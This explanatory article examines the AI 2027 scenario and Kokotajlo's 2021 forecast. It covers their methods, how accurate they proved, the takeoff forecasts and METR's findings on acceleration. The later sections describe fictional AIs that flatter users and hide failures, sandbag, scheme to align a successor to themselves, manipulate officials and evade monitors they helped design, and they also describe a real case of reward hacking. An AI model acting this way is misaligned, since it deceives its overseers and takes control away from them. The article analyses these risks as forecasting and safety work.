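# AI 2027 and Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios of AI takeover

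## What are these scenarios, and how accurate was the first one?

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research during 2027, and by the end of that year its AI systems far surpass any human. In one of the story's two endings, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. The story is meant as a forecast, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. It follows *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote alone in August 2021 that covers the years 2022 to 2026. Readers can now check nearly all of that earlier story against events.

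Kokotajlo worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced AI 2027. According to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dean, then finishing a degree at Harvard, specialises in forecasting the supply of AI chips. Alexander is a well-known blogger who joined as a volunteer.

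A few terms recur throughout. An AI is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. *Superintelligence* means an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In a 2026 podcast interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland suggested that to count as "much better", the AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median one. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence. The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer regain control, whether or not anyone notices. Lifland places it around the end of 2027 in the story, at least two years before anyone dies.

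### How the authors wrote them

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of 2022, took it as given, wrote a history of 2023, and continued year by year. He argued that in most stories, the author instead knows the ending and arranges events to reach it. He admitted that he had to make a lot up, and he expected real events to diverge from his account quickly.

AI 2027 uses the same method with more people and more time. Lifland wrote most of a first version in early 2024. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to the end, then scrapped the result and did it again. They say they weren't aiming at any particular ending, and the first one they reached was the catastrophe. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and Lifland told Filan that they asked what the world would look like if they "condition on success". So they wrote only the first ending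 without a particular outcome in mind.

About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the story. These are role-playing games in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the arrival of very advanced AI. Past players include AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan sometimes gets invaded, and a few games escalate to a world war. Each game opens in April 2027 with a superhuman coder already built, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, faster and more cheaply. Because the games assume this AI exists, they could offer evidence about how governments and companies might react, but not about whether it would exist by then.

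More than 100 people gave feedback on the drafts, including dozens of experts in AI policy or AI engineering. Alexander then rewrote several versions, including the last, to make them more engaging. The website supplements the story with numerical forecasts. The team made the forecast of computing power early and used it directly in the text. The forecasts of when coding will be automated and how fast takeoff will be came late, when changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting, so Lifland describes them mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning.

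### "What 2026 Looks Like", year by year

In the essay's version of 2022, the big AI companies have replaced GPT-3, OpenAI's text model from 2020, with systems that also learn from images and video. Chatbots are fun but erratic. Programmers start combining many model calls into larger programs, which Kokotajlo calls "bureaucracies". By 2023, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers that within about a year. The hype is enormous, although most of the new apps don't work. Almost half of the people who worry about AI risk expect a point of no return by 2030.

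In the scenario, the hype fades in 2024. Companies refine the models they have instead of training much bigger ones, new factories start to ease a chip shortage, and the US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. The AIs make dumb mistakes but don't cleverly deceive anyone. The harm also begins that year, as states and political campaigns train models to persuade, using measured shifts in people's opinions as the training signal, and news feeds and chatbots nudge users towards approved views.

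In the scenario's 2025, an AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Its developers build a large language model into a larger system, called a bureaucracy, and train the whole system by trial and error. Making models bigger is no longer fashionable, and the more interesting work is on letting them run longer before they answer. Safety researchers set traps that give AIs a chance to gain by betraying humans. Some AIs press a "kill all humans" button, but nobody is shocked, because researchers can also design setups in which AIs refuse to press it or say that Islam is true.

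By 2026 the Diplomacy technique has produced useful AI assistants. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots and the stock market goes crazy, but world economic growth hasn't sped up. Regulation is weak and patchy, and propaganda has outpaced it. Models that censor and persuade are expensive to build, so smaller groups use larger groups' software and take on its bias. The internet settles into four territories: the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay inside one and conform to its opinions. Politicians come from the same environment, so the US and many other Western governments are gridlocked.

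The last part concerns what Kokotajlo calls chatbot "class consciousness", after Marx. In the scenario, users ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day. Inconsistent answers embarrass the companies and flat denials bore the users, so training favours a consistent story. In Western-left territory, chatbots describe pains and pleasures and call the status quo unjust, while chatbots elsewhere settle on other views. The scenario ends without settling whether any of them has feelings or is being honest.

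The essay stops there, without a takeover. All the harms it describes build up gradually, through propaganda, censorship and the political paralysis that follows. Kokotajlo later disclosed in a comment under *What 2026 Looks Like* that his unfinished draft for 2027 did contain an AI takeover, and that he had stopped because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. Alexander adds in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay and that the job limited what he could say in public. Since he never published the draft, the essay's track record covers only the run-up to a takeover.

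### How the predictions held up

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026) for the magazine Asterisk. His most impressive correct prediction is probably that models would run longer before answering. He described AIs writing "notes-to-self" as they worked towards an answer, which developers now call chain of thought, and his bureaucracies closely resemble today's agent frameworks. Training costs passed $100 million when he said they would, and revenue also grew on schedule. Collier notes that OpenAI's had passed $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. The US restricted chip exports to China, as he predicted, but did so in late 2022, well before his date. AI assistants matured in 2026, as he had written. He now thinks he underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

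Kokotajlo wrongly expected new chip factories to relieve the shortage in 2024. Nearly all of them ran late, and the shortage got worse. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how slowly things move in the physical world. Kokotajlo called that a myth and pointed out that he had also predicted that self-driving cars would not boom. One wrong prediction about factories doesn't settle the disagreement, but it matters because the later years of AI 2027 depend on very rapid construction.

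An AI called Cicero reached a good human standard at the game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, though only while its opponents didn't know they were facing a machine. The game turned out to have little to do with useful agents, which developers got by training models on mathematics, coding and web research problems. Kokotajlo was right about useful agents and when they would arrive, but wrong about how developers would get them. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

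He gives himself partial credit for his prediction about chatbots' views of themselves. Companies did begin with stock denials that chatbots have feelings, and some have since moved to more nuanced answers. But he had expected competition for users to drive the change, and he now thinks he put too much weight on market forces. He also didn't foresee that people would post strange chatbot conversations online, and that these would enter the training data of later models.

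Kokotajlo says he basically missed on AI propaganda, though he is very uncertain because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. The closest thing to the separate internet territories he predicted is the split between X and Bluesky, which AI didn't cause. His best guess is that technology companies stopped wanting to steer political opinion, for reasons unrelated to what the software could do. This miss matters more than the others because AI propaganda is the main gradual harm in the essay and leads to both the divided internet and the gridlocked governments. His correct predictions were mostly about how engineers would build AI and how companies would sell it.

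The grading also calls for some caution, because Kokotajlo marked his own work and Alexander, who wrote that "He got it all right" before listing exceptions, is his co-author. Few of the predictions included numbers. Still, Collier, who describes herself as a moderate by instinct, found them "frighteningly accurate", and vagueness doesn't easily explain the accuracy of the passage on 2025.

Kokotajlo said the 2021 essay's record should raise confidence in AI 2027 by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The newer scenario covers fewer years but more technological change. The 2021 essay moves from models that predict text to agents that act, while AI 2027 goes on to large organisations of agents, AIs that never stop learning, new architectures and an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025) reports that the researcher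 Jan Kulveit has bet $800 against the team's $100 that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than its predecessor as of April 2028.

### Does the detail mislead?

Each detail added to a story makes the whole less likely, since *A and B* can never be more likely than *A* alone, but people tend to feel the opposite. In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a 1982 experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that such a suspension would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although the second event includes the first. The invasion made the combination seem more likely by supplying a reason for the suspension. Yudkowsky names detailed future histories as an obvious place to find this error.

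In *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI 2027 persuades through its narrative technique and assigns no probabilities to its steps. He supposes eight necessary steps, each independent and with a 5% chance, which gives 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. That figure shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends almost entirely on the 5% he picked. At 80% per step, the result is about 17%. The steps also aren't independent, since an AI that automates coding makes the later ones likelier. And the figure is the probability of one particular story, whereas people who fear an AI takeover fear it by any route, which is necessarily more likely. Marcus has a stronger case when he complains that AI 2027 doesn't weigh alternatives. By contrast, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK government's science office, GO-Science, combines six uncertainties into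 five different futures and doesn't single out any of them as the forecast.

The AI 2027 team replies that writing in detail exposes gaps in their thinking. Kokotajlo told Collier that stories complement probability forecasts and don't replace them, and that he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe themselves because his story had reached the point where it mattered. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* similarly argues that many policy proposals turn out to be flawed once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. The team ran into this problem when they tried to write a good ending in which humanity gets much longer to solve alignment, and couldn't find geopolitics to support it that seemed realistic.

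This is a good defence of writing scenarios but a weaker one of publishing them, because readers get the finished story without doing the exercise. Lifland acknowledges that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to a wide audience than an abstract argument does, and Yudkowsky warns about this same effect.

Lifland told Filan that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. They wrote what they thought was most likely on large questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, but were less confident about small details. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AIs end up with. They also couldn't just choose the most likely event every time. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though the odds that it happens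 at least once in two years are about even. Lifland thinks they probably included too few such events.

The omission biases the scenario towards faster AI progress. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of happening. The scenario includes none of them, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens, and any of them could slow AI down. This is partly why 2027 was the authors' single most likely year while their median estimates were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

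### Reception

Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, which Lifland puts at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He was pleased with the attention but disappointed that few people wrote strong alternative scenarios, and he thinks the title made too many readers focus on the year. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in May 2025, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and Vice President JD Vance appeared on the same podcast days later. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The group has since moved from forecasting to advice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported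 its July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee that September, according to the AI Futures Project.

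## Why does AI 2027 expect superintelligence within a year of automated coding?

Up to March 2027, when OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, the forecast mostly extends existing trends, above all the growing length of the coding tasks that AIs can finish. After that, OpenBrain's AIs do more and more of the research that produces better AIs, and the company has superintelligence nine months later. The authors were much less sure of this second stage. They thought AI progress during 2027, from roughly matching a research engineer to outperforming every human at everything, could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

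### From longer tasks to a superhuman coder

The first step relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AIs software tasks and measures how long each one takes a skilled human. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes at a given success rate, such as 80%. According to *AI 2027*, the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onwards. If the doublings keep getting quicker, by March 2027 AIs could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people years. The authors combined this trend with estimates of how much METR's tasks differ from real work to estimate a range of dates for the superhuman coder.

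A lot depends on whether the doublings speed up. Suppose the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, and by the end the AI could handle tasks of any length. If every doubling took 4.5 months, only ten would fit in the same period, and the length of tasks the AI could handle would grow roughly a thousandfold.

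The curve goes to infinity at month 45 whether today's AIs can manage one-minute tasks or one-hour tasks, so the starting point that METR measures hardly affects the final date. The date depends far more on the 10% figure. At 5%, the 45 months become 90, and at 15% they become 30. That figure is hard to estimate from a few years of data. The blogger titotal made this objection in a 2025 critique of the forecast, arguing that the result depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

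A reasonable argument for a curve of this kind is that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that fully matched them would have no finite time horizon. Under steady doubling, the horizon would always stay finite. This argument supports acceleration at some point, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

The authors have conceded a good deal. In July 2025 they updated the model, which made its median date for the superhuman coder 1.5 years later. In December they corrected a graph on the website because their model had not produced the original curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then listed two "huge weaknesses" of the whole method. The first is that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. The second is that people disagree strongly about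 how much the trend should accelerate, which can lead to vastly different predictions. This second point is very close to titotal's.

After the July correction, they still called 2027 a serious possibility. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) still considered the trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. By August they preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly the speed-up beyond 1x doubles, and extrapolate to the point where AI has automated coding. That endpoint is still uncertain, but the speed-up is more closely related to the automation of coding than the earlier trend is.

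### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The second step depends on the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier measures the pace of the whole research effort, including the time that experiments take to run.

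| Date in the scenario | State of OpenBrain's AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human staff can no longer usefully contribute | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is running at scale | 50 |

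A superhuman AI researcher is as capable at all the thinking that AI research requires as the superhuman coder is at coding. In November the company develops a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at AI research than the best human, and in December it develops superintelligence.

The multiplier in March is only 4, even though OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed. This is because coding is only one part of research. If coding took up three quarters of a project's time, doing it instantly would make the project four times faster, and adding more coders wouldn't help. The rest of the time goes on running experiments, which need chips, and on choosing which experiments to run, a skill AI 2027 calls *research taste*. In the story, research taste is hard to train because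 feedback comes slowly and there is little data. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments.

To get past this limit, OpenBrain has its new coders build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 lacks, including research taste and working in large groups. It also uses a method called iterated distillation and amplification. The company lets a model think for longer or runs many copies of it, trains a new model to produce the best results directly, and then repeats the process with the new model. Developers have used early versions of this method for years in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. In the scenario, the AIs become good enough at judging less clear-cut work for the method to spread to other tasks.

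By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, and each is better at AI research than any human. Algorithmic progress is still only 50 times faster, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run.

The multiplier also excludes growth in computing power. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms supply about half of normal AI progress and that growth in computing power supplies the rest. In June, algorithms improve 10 times faster while computing power grows as before, so total progress is about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times its old speed.

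Even rapid progress may not last long. In the authors' example, human researchers halve the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every year, until AI raises the multiplier to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before diminishing returns and hard limits stop it. A year-long takeoff therefore needs both a large multiplier and algorithms that can still be improved a lot.

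The authors dated the milestones after March by estimating how long humans alone would need to get from each one to the next, then shortening that time according to how much they expected AI to help. Both the time and the speedup are guesses about research that nobody has done. If humans alone would need twice as long as the authors think, the takeoff would also take twice as long.

### How the 2025 predictions scored

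In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with events. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories in several ways, which gave overall paces between 58% and 66%. Their headline figure was about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. In July 2026 they added that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%.

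The average covers very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that AIs would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model at the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their original, mistaken graph.

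The worst result was for the boost that AI gave to software research, which is the quantity that matters most to the takeoff. The team estimated that this boost was only 17% of its level in the scenario at that point, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, because the 21 months between April 2025 and the start of 2027 would take about 32. At the revised 75%, the same calculation gives roughly late summer 2027 to late 2028. The authors thought the 65% dates were somewhat too early because they expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. After adjusting for this, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

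### How the real 2026 compares

The scenario overestimated the size of training runs. OpenBrain's public model at the end of 2025, Agent-0, used 10²⁷ operations in training, 50 times as many as GPT-4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used under 10²⁶, less than a tenth of Agent-0's total, though a few may have used more. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes the later training by trial and error. Developers have evidently got more out of each operation than the scenario assumed, and progress that needs less computing power is harder for governments to monitor.

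Revenue is closer to the scenario. Companies usually report annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue times twelve. On that measure OpenAI reached about $20 billion in 2025, against the scenario's $18 billion. For 2026, the scenario gives OpenBrain $35 billion in total revenue over the whole year. A company that started 2026 at $20 billion annualised and grew at a steady percentage rate would need to reach about $56 billion annualised by December to take in that much.

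The most important evidence is about how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying this at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

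The doubling is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers had found most informative. The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

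Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output, for the same reason that Agent-3's enormous workforce yields a multiplier of only 4. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times faster. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, and AI speeds up only the labour, then progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra compares a tenfold increase to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth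 more than hiring nine extra colleagues.

Anthropic also reports that, as of August, Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, cited by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

### How the authors' dates have moved

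At publication, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the scenario. He told Filan that the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published.

In December 2025 the team published a new model with a lower milestone, the *automated coder*. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 they moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Recent models had kept up the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because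 Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their August update moved the dates only slightly earlier.

METR's report then shifted their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

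They calculate from METR's findings that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times faster, and say this is five months ahead of AI 2027. The size of the lead depends on the method. If half of progress comes from better algorithms, an overall speedup of 1.7 times means algorithms are improving about 2.4 times faster. The scenario reaches that speedup around January 2027, so the real one would be only a couple of months ahead. By either method, the boost from AI was far behind the scenario in February and ahead of it by November.

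Even the most aggressive version of the team's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. When the team keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They looked into why the model had failed but didn't reach strong conclusions, so the February date in particular deserves little confidence. They say the METR report was the biggest single influence on the new forecast, so much of the change depends on evidence the public can't see.

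### Will the acceleration continue?

The scenario requires each improvement to make the next one come faster, rather than a one-time doubling. The gains also have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers call this process a *software intelligence explosion* when it happens through better algorithms, without new chips or data centres.

Patel, who until recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AIs have done best. A company can test whether a new training method works, and doesn't much care whether anyone understands why. An AI that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore discover a lot. This argument is good for methods that can be tested in small experiments, but weaker for methods whose benefits only appear at full scale.

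The researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss that problem in Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Some major advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only help at large scale, so a huge workforce of AI researchers with small experiment budgets might miss the next one. Davidson thinks a shortage of data wouldn't halt the process. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

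Kokotajlo debated the question in November 2026 with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than a person needs, to disappear fairly quickly once that happens.

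Erdil mainly doubts the feedback loop. For Kokotajlo to be right, AIs must keep finding much better ways to use a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, through many orders of magnitude of improvement. That would give something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that the loop would go that far. METR's finding doesn't settle the matter, since Anthropic made its progress while its computing power was still growing.

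Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan. But for 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.

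## How do the AIs in the scenario gain control?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs gain control mostly because people give it to them. OpenBrain's leaders, then US officials, then the military hand decisions to an AI that has better judgment than they do, and each group has a sensible reason at the time. The handover ends in disaster because the AI has its own goals and hides them.

### How Agent-4 becomes misaligned

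OpenBrain trains its AIs to follow a document called the *Spec*, which lists goals and rules such as helping the user and obeying the law. But the company can't check whether an AI has really adopted the Spec, because an AI that sincerely follows it may behave the same in tests as one that follows it only as long as that is useful.

Training mainly rewards results. The trainers can reward honesty only where they know the true answer, which is in narrow areas such as well-defined machine learning problems. Elsewhere, a convincing falsehood scores as well as the truth. Agent-3 therefore becomes honest about what the trainers can check and learns to look good on everything else. It flatters users, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull experiments look exciting. These incidents become rarer with training, which could mean that Agent-3 is more honest or that it lies better.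 It isn't plotting against anyone, though, and AI 2027 compares it to the many people who keep their heads down and do their jobs.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets far more training, mostly on long projects shared by huge teams of copies. Gaining knowledge, resources and influence helps with nearly every project. At first, the AI pursues them to be a better assistant. But working through that reasoning every time takes effort and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the AI comes to want them for their own sake. By September 2027, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, since that happens all the time, but the collective of copies tries to preserve itself,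 much as a company does.

Agent-3 helps to supervise this training, but Agent-4 is more capable and knows what looks good to Agent-3. People can't read Agent-4's reasoning either. OpenBrain's earlier models reasoned in words, but from March 2027 they use "neuralese", in which a model passes long lists of numbers back to itself. Choosing one word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information, and neuralese could convey over 1,000 times as much. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and *AI 2027* says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

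Lifland gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to this specific outcome, in which the AI comes to value generally useful things for themselves. That estimate excludes the many other goals that would also count as misaligned. He told Filan that the team had no model of alignment comparable to its takeoff model. Misalignment was the team's median view when they started, and he describes himself as "generally confused" about the chance that alignment goes well.

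AI 2027 cites a real case in which OpenAI caught one of its models cheating its grading system during training, partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. This is good evidence that training can reward cheating, but much weaker evidence that an AI would form long-term plans against its developer.

### Why Agent-4 stays inside the company

In many earlier takeover stories, the AI escapes from its data centre. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this is possible but not the most likely course. Lifland told Filan that leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would have little computing power, and the AIs still inside the companies would soon overtake it. Spreading further would also make it more likely to be noticed. If an AI stays and seems trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it make more and more of the company's decisions and bring it into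 the government.

Staying also lets Agent-4 design its successor. OpenBrain asks it to build an Agent-5 that follows the Spec, but Agent-4 secretly plans to build one that serves Agent-4. The research for both is so similar that Agent-4 can do most of it openly. Agent-4's drives conflict, and it hasn't worked out what it ultimately wants, so it gives Agent-5 the simpler goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

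Filan asked why Agent-4 succeeds in aligning its successor on the first attempt when people find alignment so hard. Lifland agreed that a problem that is hard for people is probably somewhat hard for AIs too. His main answer was that Agent-4 can put in far more effort, perhaps at least 1,000 times as much after adjusting for quality. The secure part of OpenBrain has about ten people with real experience of the problem, compared with 300,000 copies of Agent-4. It may also be easier for an AI to pass on its own goals than for people to instil different ones.

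All this is speculative, and the strategy depends on it. Lifland thinks an AI that can't align its successor has the strongest case for escaping, since it would lose out either way.

Staying inside the company also makes the most sense for an AI if that company is far ahead. Filan pointed out that if three companies were level, an AI that captured one of them might influence only a third of the government. Lifland now expects a closer race than the one in the scenario. He thinks that would make escape less attractive too, because rival companies' AIs could help search for an AI that had escaped.

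### The committee's decision

OpenBrain gets a warning in September 2027. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment research when testers add random noise to Agent-4's workings, as if it had been holding back. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to, but these tools also raise false alarms. Researchers have deliberately made other models misaligned and found that OpenBrain's methods can't reliably detect or fix them. This suggests that the company could miss a scheming AI, but not that Agent-4 is one. *AI 2027* adds in a footnote that a real company might very plausibly notice nothing at all.

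The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design something more transparent. But DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, is only two months behind, partly because Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

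The worried researchers tell the committee that if it keeps trusting Agent-4, there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, a difference of two people's votes.

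### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4's goals unchanged. In November 2027, it puts Agent-5 to work inside the company. The Oversight Committee soon gives Agent-5 more freedom to run data centres, develop products, lobby the government and help the military. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. Agent-5 also gives the members the evidence it knows will reassure them. The monitoring system stays in place, but Agent-5 designed much of it. An outdated model does most of the monitoring, because OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more to run a less capable AI.

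China is now three months behind, and its researchers have frightened its leader by arguing that AIs may be misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. The US president refuses because America is winning.

In December, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders start consulting Agent-5 directly, most of them for hours every day. They still formally make the decisions, but they increasingly rely on its advice. Each has good reason to, since Agent-5 is the best adviser they have ever had and people who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. Agent-5 slants its advice and brokers favours between politicians. AI 2027 deliberately avoids assuming that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything, and says the story would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

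*AI 2027* calls December 2027 "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, though nobody notices. People could probably still switch Agent-5 off if it attempted a coup, so it doesn't attempt one. The economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and those who warn that Agent-5 is gathering power have only circumstantial evidence. Earlier warnings about AI disasters didn't come true, so most people ignore the new ones.

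By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always follow its recommendations. OpenBrain releases it to the public after showing that it would refuse to help people who want to do harm. It would in fact refuse, but this doesn't show whether Agent-5 has harmful plans of its own. Many people lose their jobs, but the AIs in government manage the change so well, and politicians are so generous, that people are happy to be replaced by AI.

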